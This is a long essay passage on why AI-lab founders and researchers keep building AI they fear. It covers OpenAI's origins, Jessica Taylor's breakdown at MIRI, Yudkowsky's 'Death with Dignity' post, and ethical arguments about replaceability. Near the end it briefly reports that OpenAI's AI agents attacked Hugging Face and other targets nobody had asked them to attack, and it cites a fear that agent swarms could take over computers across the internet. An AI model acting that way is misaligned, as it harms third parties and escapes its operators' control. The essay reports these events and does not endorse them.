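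Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was "irked" in 2017 by OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit. He later worked at Anthropic, which has been a for-profit from the start.

OpenAI dates the start of xAI, Musk's own AI company, to March 2023. That same month, Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months. By 2025 he was saying that AI would arrive whether or not he took part. He still feared concentrated power, but his concern was now OpenAI, the lab he had helped to found. In a text from May 2023, released at the trial, he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI" through its deal with OpenAI. Musk was suing OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission, but xAI is also a for-profit company, as Legum (2026) points out in *The humiliating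 cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

In April 2016 Musk told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that OpenAI was "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Ten years later he thought it had, according to The News International, because the founding of OpenAI, followed by Anthropic's split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. Musk competes with both companies, but he is also admitting his own mistake, which makes the remark more credible. If he is right, OpenAI failed the break-even test for a new entrant, unless it reduced the danger in some other way by more than the extra speed added. Nobody can say how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI.

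### From Google to OpenAI to China

The rival changed several times, and so did the proposed response.

| When | Who was worried | About whom | What they wanted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Start a new lab |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Pay whatever recruits cost |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | China | Turn OpenAI into a for-profit |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Musk | Refuse him control |
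| January 2018 | Musk | Google | Expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work or both |
| October 2020 | Altman | DeepMind | Take Microsoft's money |
| May 2023 | Musk | OpenAI and Microsoft | Build up xAI |
| 2026 | Amodei | Authoritarian governments | Slow development without stopping it |

A sceptic can read the table as a history of rationalisation. Most of the responses gave more money, computing power or influence to the person who was worried. Nobody in the released emails wrote that Google had become less dangerous before moving on to another rival. The July 2017 exchange fits this reading particularly well, because Musk and Brockman had discussed dropping the nonprofit structure eight days before the news story about China, so the story was "another" reason for a change they were already considering. OpenAI brought up national competition again in December 2024. In a post arguing that Musk should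 compete in the marketplace rather than in court, it wrote that the United States had to remain the global leader in AI.

However, the leading developers did change, and someone who sincerely fears whoever is ahead will name a different rival when the lead changes. In January 2018 Karpathy credited Google with about a third of all AI research. OpenAI moved to the front after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Chinese companies later built strong models. Musk also worried about China while he still worried about Google, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people invented each threat when the last one stopped being persuasive. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing a donor over their fears, and Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never held any equity in OpenAI.

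One way to test whether such a fear is sincere is to look for a condition under which the person would stop. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed, because it stated such a condition in 2018 but later left it out of its principles. On balance, the emails suggest that the founders' fear was real, and that at least once they used it to support a decision they were already making for other reasons.

### Who still looks careful

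OpenAI's claim to be the careful lab has suffered most, partly because a trial exposed its files. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, its chief executive, once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She said he was not telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Things* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati now runs a competing company, but she was speaking under oath about a specific event. If her account is right, Altman misled a senior colleague about one of the precautions that were supposed to set OpenAI apart.

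Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the new mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost word for word the one in the 2018 charter, which also left "safe" out of that sentence. The charter also made detailed safety commitments, and what happened to those matters more.

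*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost in May. He lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) describes both sides as surrendering the "moral high ground", which Brockman had called OpenAI's biggest tool in 2018.

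Anthropic has kept more of its reputation. Even Musk calls Amodei a principled person who is really worried about AI. But a company can mean well without being able to build AI safely, and in September 2026 Hubinger acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

xAI has had the hardest time presenting itself as careful. In July 2025 it apologised after its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. A year later Musk proposed that the leading labs should have a week or two to test each other's models before release, because he trusted a rival to be honest about a model's faults. His proposal would apply to xAI as well, and it wouldn't require anyone to decide in advance which company was the careful one.

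## Strain inside an institute that thought time was short, 2015 to 2022

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley much smaller than OpenAI, worried about both OpenAI and Google, the company OpenAI's founders feared. It had grown out of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was still trying to work out how to make a powerful AI friendly before somebody built one that wasn't. Jessica Taylor did research there from 2015 until June 2017, and that October she had a psychotic episode.

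Taylor's two essays, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) and *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), are the most detailed first-person account of this kind of pressure. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit close to MIRI that runs workshops on clear thinking. An infohazard is information that could do harm just by spreading. Taylor was writing four years later about a time that ended in serious illness, so her memory may be unreliable in places. But former colleagues replied publicly and she corrected several passages, so readers can compare her memories with theirs.

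### How it became one person's job

Taylor had a master's degree from Stanford and a job offer from Google when she chose to work at MIRI for less money, because alignment seemed the more important problem. She enjoyed it at first and did some of her best research there. She knew that some people suspected MIRI of being a cult, but this didn't bother her much, because she was willing to accept that a rare kind of research was hugely important if the most reasonable ideas implied it.

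The people around Taylor then began to expect AGI much sooner. At a conference in early 2017, another attendee mentioned a "short timelines bug" that was going around, because a prominent researcher was convincing people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's leaders also came to expect AGI sooner, and people put a lot of effort into persuading Taylor. A colleague who worked at MIRI over almost exactly the same period remembers this too, but didn't find it sinister, because the leaders sincerely believed time was short and a team with little time does better if everyone takes that possibility seriously.

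Taylor recalls that the small team planned to produce a complete formal theory of values, decisions and self-improvement, and to use it to finish a friendly AI before the rest of the world combined could build AGI. The leaders thought AGI was probably less than 20 years away. People said MIRI could get there first because it was "actually trying" and others weren't. Several also said there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky.

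Taylor calls this sort of belief a "rarity narrative". Her colleague agreed that MIRI had one and thought it would be odd if it didn't, since anyone who thought another group was just as capable should join that group. Staff joked about how much the chance of success would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher. They usually agreed that losing Yudkowsky would hurt most, though a couple of the others together counted for more than he did.

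The belief that few people can do the work greatly increases what each of them seems to owe. In the earlier example, a researcher who raised the careful side's chance of finishing first by a tenth of a percentage point saved 2.4 million lives on average. If she believes that only ten people can do the work and that together they can add 10 percentage points, her share is one point, or 24 million lives. Taylor remembers going through the ways other people weren't up to solving alignment and concluding that "it was uniquely my job to solve the problem".

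She says that when she suggested convincing people at DeepMind to care about alignment, Yudkowsky and her boss, Nate Soares, called the idea naive. By her account, they thought DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons, so it was reasonable for MIRI to compete by building precursors to AGI itself.

Soares remembers this differently. In a reply under *Occupational Infohazards*, he said that he favored talking to the leading labs and had done so, but didn't expect them to slow down soon enough. He thought MIRI was more likely to succeed by solving alignment first and persuading people afterward. Taylor answered that trying to finish before DeepMind was still competing, particularly since MIRI at the time counted some work on making AI more capable as part of alignment. In both accounts, MIRI, a nonprofit with no product to sell, was trying to finish before a company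 it didn't think it could persuade to leave the race in time.

Taylor says MIRI put less time pressure on its staff than its beliefs about AGI might suggest. Her hours were reasonable and were not the source of the strain, but she had very little life outside work, because her friends and a housemate came from the same community and she had grown distant from her family and old friends. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* suspects that the field has mostly recreated ordinary high-pressure office life, with long hours, poor boundaries and competition for status, but Taylor's experience only partly fits that description.

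### Secrecy

As timelines shortened, MIRI became secretive. Taylor recalls a rule that researchers should not ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, saying that discussing the question openly would make AI come sooner.

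Soares says the researchers themselves wanted some projects closed. They then kept having the same discussions about who could know what, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble, and hoped they would get back to work. Anyone could still publish their own research. Taylor clearly remembers hearing the rule from the leaders at a meeting and complaining about it, and she thinks they may have changed it afterwards. Her colleague doesn't recall any ban on knowing roughly what other people were doing, but does recall that the secrecy had more to do with the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which somebody would immediately use any new advance, than with timelines.

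Secrecy made the alarming claims hard to check. Taylor complains that MIRI withheld the information staff needed to judge its claims, and to judge whether it had to withhold anything. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the discussion under her second essay, one reader highlighted another's summary of the problem, which was that people they respected had decided the world would end very soon and "were making it extremely difficult for us to check their work". Secrecy can also hold back research, a concern Thomas Kwa raised after a later spell at MIRI, according to *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*.

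It also let misunderstandings last. For four years, Taylor believed Soares had told her that the pieces needed for AGI were probably already out there, that he couldn't safely tell her how to assemble them, and that she was capable of working it out. She found this ridiculous to expect of anyone. Soares replied that he had never thought she could design a working AGI. During an argument about timelines, he had said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing ideas were already in print. Separately, he often recommended that researchers try every six months or so to sketch a program for a friendly AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to see exactly where they got stuck. Taylor then corrected her essay to say what he had meant.

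Taylor compares the stress to that of a spy whose secrets could put other people at risk. Combined with the race argument, it left her with no safe option, because working too slowly would let somebody careless finish first, and saying the wrong thing about AI might help them do it. A friend who saw her during the crisis recalls her worrying that it might be wrong to take any action that could possibly harm others.

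By then Taylor had scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done moral harm or being about to do it. She asks whether it is surprising that someone who had heard for over a year that a blog post might destroy the world would come to believe that she could destroy it with her thoughts.

Soares agrees with part of the worldview Taylor describes but did not share her guilt. He thinks people alive today can affect the future enormously, especially those who work on AI. But if humanity destroyed itself, he would not blame alignment researchers more for having been closer to the problem. He did not recognise the outlook that Taylor felt pushed into, and says he told her more than once that it was fine to disagree with him.

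### The breakdown and the argument about its cause

In autumn 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI, Taylor took a psychedelic drug and then went three nights without sleep. She had been using psychedelics partly to fix several deep mental problems at once, an aim she now calls overly ambitious. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for days she lay almost motionless for fear of hurting the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and had severe depression for months afterwards.

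Taylor directly connects the episode to her job in AI strategy, which included thinking about futures in which an AI causes suffering on an enormous scale. During the episode, she believed she was creating one. Soares says he mentioned those possibilities rarely and in passing, and advises people against dwelling on them. He used to talk bluntly about large disasters because he disliked the pressure to make AI risk sound tame. He has since learned that such talk might trigger psychotic episodes in people who are prone to them, and he considers that a much better reason to choose milder examples.

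Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, offered a different explanation in a comment on the first essay. Taylor had described several breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. Alexander wrote that most, perhaps all, of the people affected belonged to a social circle around a former leader of MIRI, or to a group that had split off from it. He said the circle regarded both ordinary society and MIRI as deeply corrupt, and encouraged people to break free through painful conversations and often psychedelics. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Readers liked the explanation, and by December his comment had 382 points while Taylor's essay had fallen from over 200 to 61.

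Taylor rejected it. She had tried psychedelics before she talked much with the former leader, and she already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, so talking to him was a relief. Two other people who knew him and had also been psychotic wrote that he was not the main cause of their episodes, and one of them blamed very casual drug use that he had criticised. Taylor also pointed out that his worldview was hardly darker than the one she heard at work, where people thought everyone would probably die within 20 years and that those responsible could not be reasoned with.

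She admitted in the comments that she had a reason to defend him, because he was her friend, and said this had probably made her write in a more "lawyer-y" way. Alexander talked to the former leader, who denied the account. They agreed only that a group of related psychotic episodes had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. After the second essay, Alexander wrote that he generally accepted Taylor's facts about the circle. He now thought that the former leader's ideas and the drugs might have contributed but were not the sole cause, and he said he knew nothing about the atmosphere at MIRI.

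There is less disagreement here than the argument's reputation suggests, but it's still unclear how far to trust Taylor's descriptions of other people. Soares believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but said that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and that throwaway remarks of his had become central to her story. Another critic, who went through the second essay point by point, complained that she often presented her own inferences as things people had said or done. For example, believing that DeepMind won't listen is different from believing that it is trying to destroy the world.

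Taylor accepted some of these criticisms and dismissed others as quibbles. She said she had never meant to accuse Soares of deliberately coercing her, and that her sense of danger at the time had been "pretty wrong" and had made her more afraid than she needed to be. Her account is therefore stronger evidence of what she felt and believed than of what her colleagues said. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and she thinks the job was good for her career.

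### What one case can show

Nobody can tell from Taylor's case whether the belief in a race made her ill. She had a family history of bipolar disorder and says she was already prone to scrupulosity. The drugs and the lost sleep came just before the episode, and she had left MIRI months earlier. Most of her colleagues heard the same arguments about AI and did not become psychotic. We also can't know what would have happened if she had taken the job at Google.

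Counting other cases doesn't help much, because it isn't clear which group to count. Taylor reports at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR. Suppose, for illustration, that all four people had a first psychotic episode within the same three years, and that 50 in every 100,000 young adults have one each year. Among 200 people, you would expect about 0.3 cases in that time, so four would be alarming. Among 3,000, you would expect four or five. Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR at the time, later put the wider community in the San Francisco area at several thousand, and thought many of the bad episodes had happened at its edges, in shared houses of mostly unemployed people.

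Taylor's colleague thought that serious mental health problems were more common around MIRI than elsewhere. Even if that is right, the community may attract people who are already vulnerable, since those who will question everything they grew up with and take the end of the world seriously may be less stable. A reader asked Taylor what share of curious graduate students would suffer as she did in the same environment. She guessed 30%, but said it was hard to estimate.

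The case is more useful for showing how such a belief can affect a vulnerable person. It shaped Taylor's specific fear that she would harm the whole world by acting badly, which closely resembles what she had heard at work. Her colleague, who disagreed with her on some points, confirmed that the leaders had shortened their timelines, that MIRI had become more secretive, and that staff believed very few people could do the job. The colleague also noticed that scrupulosity was common to several of the breakdowns.

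This colleague stayed in touch with family and kept going to social dances with friends who had nothing to do with AI. Those ties may have been protective, though people who are coping well also find it easier to keep them up.

Salamon takes up the same problem in a later discussion, which Adele Lopez started in *Adele Lopez's Shortform* out of frustration that the community seemed so relaxed about psychosis. Salamon thinks Yudkowsky in effect told readers of his early writing that everything except this work was meaningless. Many people came because of that writing, and hardly anyone felt responsible for looking after them. She says Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book still treats the danger as important but doesn't undermine the rest of people's lives in that way. Another participant described how the wish to save the world can take over until a person neglects their health, friends and basic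 chores, and then everything fails at once. These are impressions from people who have seen many cases, and nobody in the discussion had figures.

### "Death with Dignity"

In 2017 MIRI started new lines of research that seemed urgent and that most excited its leaders. In 2020 it reported limited progress on them. By late 2021 Soares was writing that he knew of no plan for a very good future that had "much hope worth speaking of".

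On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, the forum where Taylor had posted her essays. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. At the end, an imaginary reader asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replied that of course it was, but then told the reader to decide which world to believe in by working out what was true.

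He defined a unit of dignity as a doubling of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are *s* / (1 − *s*) for a survival chance of *s*. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. With eight billion people alive, the first improvement saves 8 million lives on average and the second more than 1.3 billion. Because both add about the same dignity, work that doubles a tiny chance of survival still feels worth doing.

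Yudkowsky still saw reason to keep working, because anything that really improved the odds of survival was dignified, and accepting death quietly did not improve them. He proposed earning some dignity as a goal that people could reach even if they thought the world was almost certainly lost. If only saving the world would satisfy them, they would expect to fail whatever they did. He said that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, and had partly burned himself out. He was now taking some time off and could be a little kind to himself.

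Yudkowsky also warned against the temptation to act as though a clever scheme will work because, if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. He called this an escape from an uncomfortable world into an imaginary one. The warning applies equally to a lab that races to build AI and, because the alternative is too bleak to plan for, assumes its own system will be safe.

His advice on distress was less comforting. He told people who felt like running through the streets wailing to break down in private or talk to a trusted friend, because public panic would make the belief look foolish. Someone like Taylor, who had found silence so hard, would still have to manage her feelings for the sake of the cause.

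Readers disagreed about the post's effect. Some were relieved to hear somebody say plainly what they already feared, and to have permission to do their best without expecting to win. The commenter AI_WAIFU answered that, emotionally, aiming to die with dignity was the same as giving up. He said he would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and he expected the post to push people into "ineffective doomerism". Others were upset that they couldn't tell how much of the post was a joke.

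A few days later Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, proposed an alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win you a losing game. A good player identifies those cards and plays as if one will come. This approach keeps people aiming at survival, which may suit those who found Yudkowsky's version crushing. It also brings back the risk Yudkowsky had warned about, because desperate people can easily imagine a chance of winning that doesn't exist.

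Whether the post helped someone probably depended on what was troubling them. It could ease a sense of obligation, because nobody has a duty to achieve the impossible, but it could only worsen dread, because a respected expert was now saying that everyone would die. Even the relief from obligation was incomplete for scrupulous readers, since dignity has no upper limit and Yudkowsky never said how much was enough.

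## Why people who fear the technology go on building it

Yudkowsky's fear of AI led him to stop trying to build it quickly, and later to oppose anyone building superintelligence with today's methods. Several people who run or helped found frontier labs also say AI may cause a catastrophe, but they keep building it. Outsiders often conclude they must be lying, either about the danger or about their reasons for continuing, but there are at least six other explanations, most of which don't require anyone to lie.

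### The odds they give

At a Washington conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He was more interested in the 75% chance that they would go really well, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. Most of the other figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

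| Who | Role | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom" |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Jan Leike | Former head of superintelligence alignment at OpenAI | 10–90% | "Doom" |
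| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing everyone within a decade |

These numbers are all personal guesses, and they don't measure the same thing. Legg's is from 2011 and applies only if human-level AI has arrived, while Hubinger's covers a fixed period. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or humans losing control of society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, who also founded an AI company, calls any such number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, so it isn't puzzling that he builds AI, as it is with people who put the chance at 10% or more.

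### They may believe the race argument

Someone who accepts the race argument can put the danger at 25% and still build AI, because they think it would be higher if they stopped. Amodei gave a similar account of himself in November 2026, when he wrote that he had once faced the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because the builders' choices change it. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though he didn't say what would persuade it.

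Amodei would have a reason to build AI even if he had no rivals, because he expects it to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago.

Some of the best evidence of sincerity comes from a critic. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026, partly because of doubts that the company made the world better off. Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) still describes the founding premise as sincere and the staff as altruistic. That carries some weight, because calling them cynics would have made the criticism easier to make.

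Zarkesh thinks the sincerity is part of the problem. If you believe your lab will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead becomes a moral duty, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable.

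The argument also gives people a motive to think badly of their rivals, since a lab has less reason to race a careful competitor. Zarkesh found the work harder to defend as competitors came to share Anthropic's concerns, and reports seeing the full extent of the motivated reasoning (reasoning toward a conclusion one wants to reach) only after leaving.

If builders really are motivated by the race argument, they should become less willing to race as their opinion of rivals improves. They should also give the same reasons in private as in public, and the OpenAI founders' emails show that at least some did.

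### Pay, status and curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares give the other five explanations. They are campaigning to stop the development of superintelligence, and they say parts of their account are guesses.

One explanation is that building AI is in each person's private interest. An OpenAI researcher may think that the company will destroy the world whether or not they work there, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it instead. On this view, refusing the job would change almost nothing and would mean giving up a salary of six or seven figures and perhaps a share of the winners' power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things" but contains some truth.

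A few people have more or less said that they do it for the money. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, repeats a New Yorker story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked how he could keep building it, he said that in the meantime he got to have "a nice house and car".

In June 2025 Musk said that he had been dragging his feet on AI, but had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could be a spectator or a participant, and he said, "I'd rather be a participant." He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

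In this remark, Musk treated the technology as inevitable but didn't make the rest of the race argument. He didn't say that he would be more careful than anyone else, or that his joining would make the outcome safer. Someone who only wants to take part has no particular reason to slow down when a rival does.

Money doesn't keep everyone at an AI company. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. But according to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, he had been there for only a few months and none of it had vested, so he would have had to stay to earn it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, tried to limit money's influence on his judgment in advance. In *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave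 or see his shares lose value, but he admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all, since he might one day have to judge that further training was unsafe.

Curiosity is an incentive too. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Joseph Rotblat had heard much the same from colleagues at Los Alamos.

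If incentives explain most of the behaviour, people with a lot of unvested equity should be the quietest about the danger, and they should speak up once the equity vests. A company could check this from its own records, but outsiders can't.

### A culture that is used to the risk

Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei put the chance of catastrophe for civilization at 10–25%, which is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers can say such things calmly because everyone around them does.

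People who build AI despite fearing it have been compared to anesthetists. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients. Anesthetists studied these deaths extensively but were used to them, and the rate seemed low compared with death rates from surgery. In the 1980s, a simple set of monitoring standards cut the rate of deaths from anesthesia by a factor of about a hundred.

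The lab's social life may help make the risk seem normal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with similar people discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Axios presents this as a sketch of a type and doesn't say how many staff live that way.

The bridge comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that a bridge engineer's figure comes from measurements and calculations, while Amodei's is a hunch. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right to reply that hunches can be too low as well as too high, and that an engineer who had only hunches should worry more. The second, more serious weakness is that no bridge gets built if an ordinary engineer refuses, whereas another company may build the AI anyway. Suppose that a reckless firm was about to open a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse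 and nobody could prevent it. An engineer who replaced it with one that had a 20% chance would save lives, even though 20% is unacceptable by any normal standard. But that engineer would presumably also call for the road to be closed.

If this explanation is right, newcomers and outsiders should be much more shocked by the risk than insiders. That happened in September 2026, when Coxon's post repeated a warning that researchers had been giving for years and drew 169 million views in five days. People who leave should also come to find the risk strange again. Zarkesh's experience fits, but people who leave often had doubts already.

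### Optimism about one's own plan

Founders tend to overestimate their chances of success, and planners of large projects tend to underestimate delays. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about specific faults, and promises that the chance of trouble is at most 20%. They say that lab leaders have no plan that addresses the known technical problems in even mild detail, and that each has become attached to some attractive general idea. Accomplished scientists can become attached to ideas in this way too. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer.

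Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence supports part of this, as does Amodei's confidence that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. However, it would be odd for a blind optimist to put the risk at 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people give such numbers when they can't deny the risk but don't want to worry anyone. On that reasoning, a leader who says 1% and one who says 25% are both optimists, so the number can't be evidence for or against their optimism.

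A better check would be to ask leaders whether they give their own lab much better odds than they would give a competitor with the same plan. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Belief that isn't felt

A person can accept an argument without expecting its conclusion to happen to them. In 2015 Sam Altman joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that he was picturing his friends dead. They use the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe the lack of grief or horror in the remark. In 2006 Yudkowsky noted that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer could discuss human extinction calmly.

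Coxon made a similar complaint about OpenAI, where he had worked for most of the previous three years, and he asked lab researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like. But tone is weak evidence of what someone feels, since frightened people make jokes too. Musk expressed strong feeling in a private email about the "extreme mental stress" that DeepMind caused him.

If people believe in the danger only in the abstract, a vivid event should change their behaviour more than another good argument does. Amodei may be an example. He called a slowdown untenable in one essay and asked for one in a later essay. In the summer between the two, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. But he also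 gave another reason, that AI had begun to speed up its own development, so the incident may not have been what changed his mind.

### Who starts a lab

The last of the six explanations is about who ends up running a lab. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the people who fully understood the danger didn't found AI companies, and that the founders had somehow convinced themselves it would be fine. The two say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand.

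The people who build a risky technology can underestimate its danger even if everyone is honest. Suppose that the true risk is 50%, that people's estimates are spread evenly from 30% to 70%, and that only those who put it below 35% are willing to build. One person in eight then starts a lab, and these founders all sincerely give estimates that are more than 15 points too low.

Selection explains why founders as a group might be too optimistic, but not why a particular person who puts the risk at 25% or 50% keeps building. It also doesn't explain why some people who fear the worst join labs later. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 while warning that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and that most people could then die.

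Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that lab staff adopted the race argument after the fact. They say that when parents ask researchers why they are doing this, the researchers answer that otherwise China will do it first, which isn't what they said when OpenAI began. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess, and the founders' emails show that it is partly right. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was already making the same argument, but about Google rather than China.

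### Ng's opposite account

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thinks the fear itself needs explaining. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, he argues that well-informed people warn of extinction partly because they benefit from it. Large companies can use the fear to push governments into burdening their competitors, including developers who give their models away. Start-ups can impress investors by suggesting that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Raising the alarm also gets people attention and lets them play the savior. Ng has watched people begin with mild warnings, get praised and become more alarmist. He thinks some then keep going to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

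Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They suspect that in 2015 talented executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue, even if they hadn't really absorbed the idea.

Coxon reports that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and express fear in private, the opposite of what one would expect if Ng is right. Ng's account also does not easily explain people who gave up money because of their fears, such as Jessica Taylor, who turned down Google. Alarm can also hurt business. Axios reports that the labs' worst-case scenario is both American parties rushing to slow or stop AI. Still, Hubinger's warning came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for marketing.

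Ng concedes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to argue about policies. His point about consistency also applies to builders, because someone who founded a lab for the good of humanity is under pressure to keep believing that founding it was a good idea.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Builders often defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Yudkowsky used this argument in 1999 to explain why he would not oppose the developers of nanotechnology. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined it in the paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, where one example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Most people don't take the excuse very seriously in such cases, but Glover thought that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it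 very hard to challenge.

Glover separated it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* list his answers to that claim, including "size illusions" and the case of the bean bandits. A hundred bandits each steal a bowl of a hundred beans from a different villager. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager would notice. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit bears a hundredth of the blame for every missing lunch, which adds up to the blame for one whole lunch.

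The same calculation applies to AI. If a thousand researchers together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each researcher's share of the increase is 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that share amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

Dividing up the harm doesn't answer a researcher who says that a replacement would do exactly the same work. But the salaries labs pay are evidence against that claim, since a company has little reason to pay someone seven figures if the next candidate is just as good. A replacement may also take months to find.

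Replaceability also undermines the sense of duty that the race argument creates. If a researcher's refusal would change nothing, taking the job can't make the careful lab more likely to win, so they may be free to take it but have no duty to. A whole lab can make the argument more consistently, because it claims that its replacement would be worse rather than the same.

Glover distinguished between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who doesn't vote, which adds no work for anyone else. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* gives the objection that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. This objection is strongest when people are working together. A researcher who broke an agreed pause would be cheating those who kept it, but it is harder to say who is cheated when everybody is racing.

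Glover thought that refusing to do a job can have effects beyond whether the job gets done. In a passage Stafforini reproduces, he writes that "acts of moral independence" help create a climate with less social pressure. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do Coxon's work, but his resignation got senators talking about AI within two days.

Glover also worried that if people learned that "it makes no difference" is sometimes a good argument, they would use it to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. He considered whether only a few people should know this. That is no longer possible in AI, where nearly everyone has heard the argument.

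### What psychologists have tested

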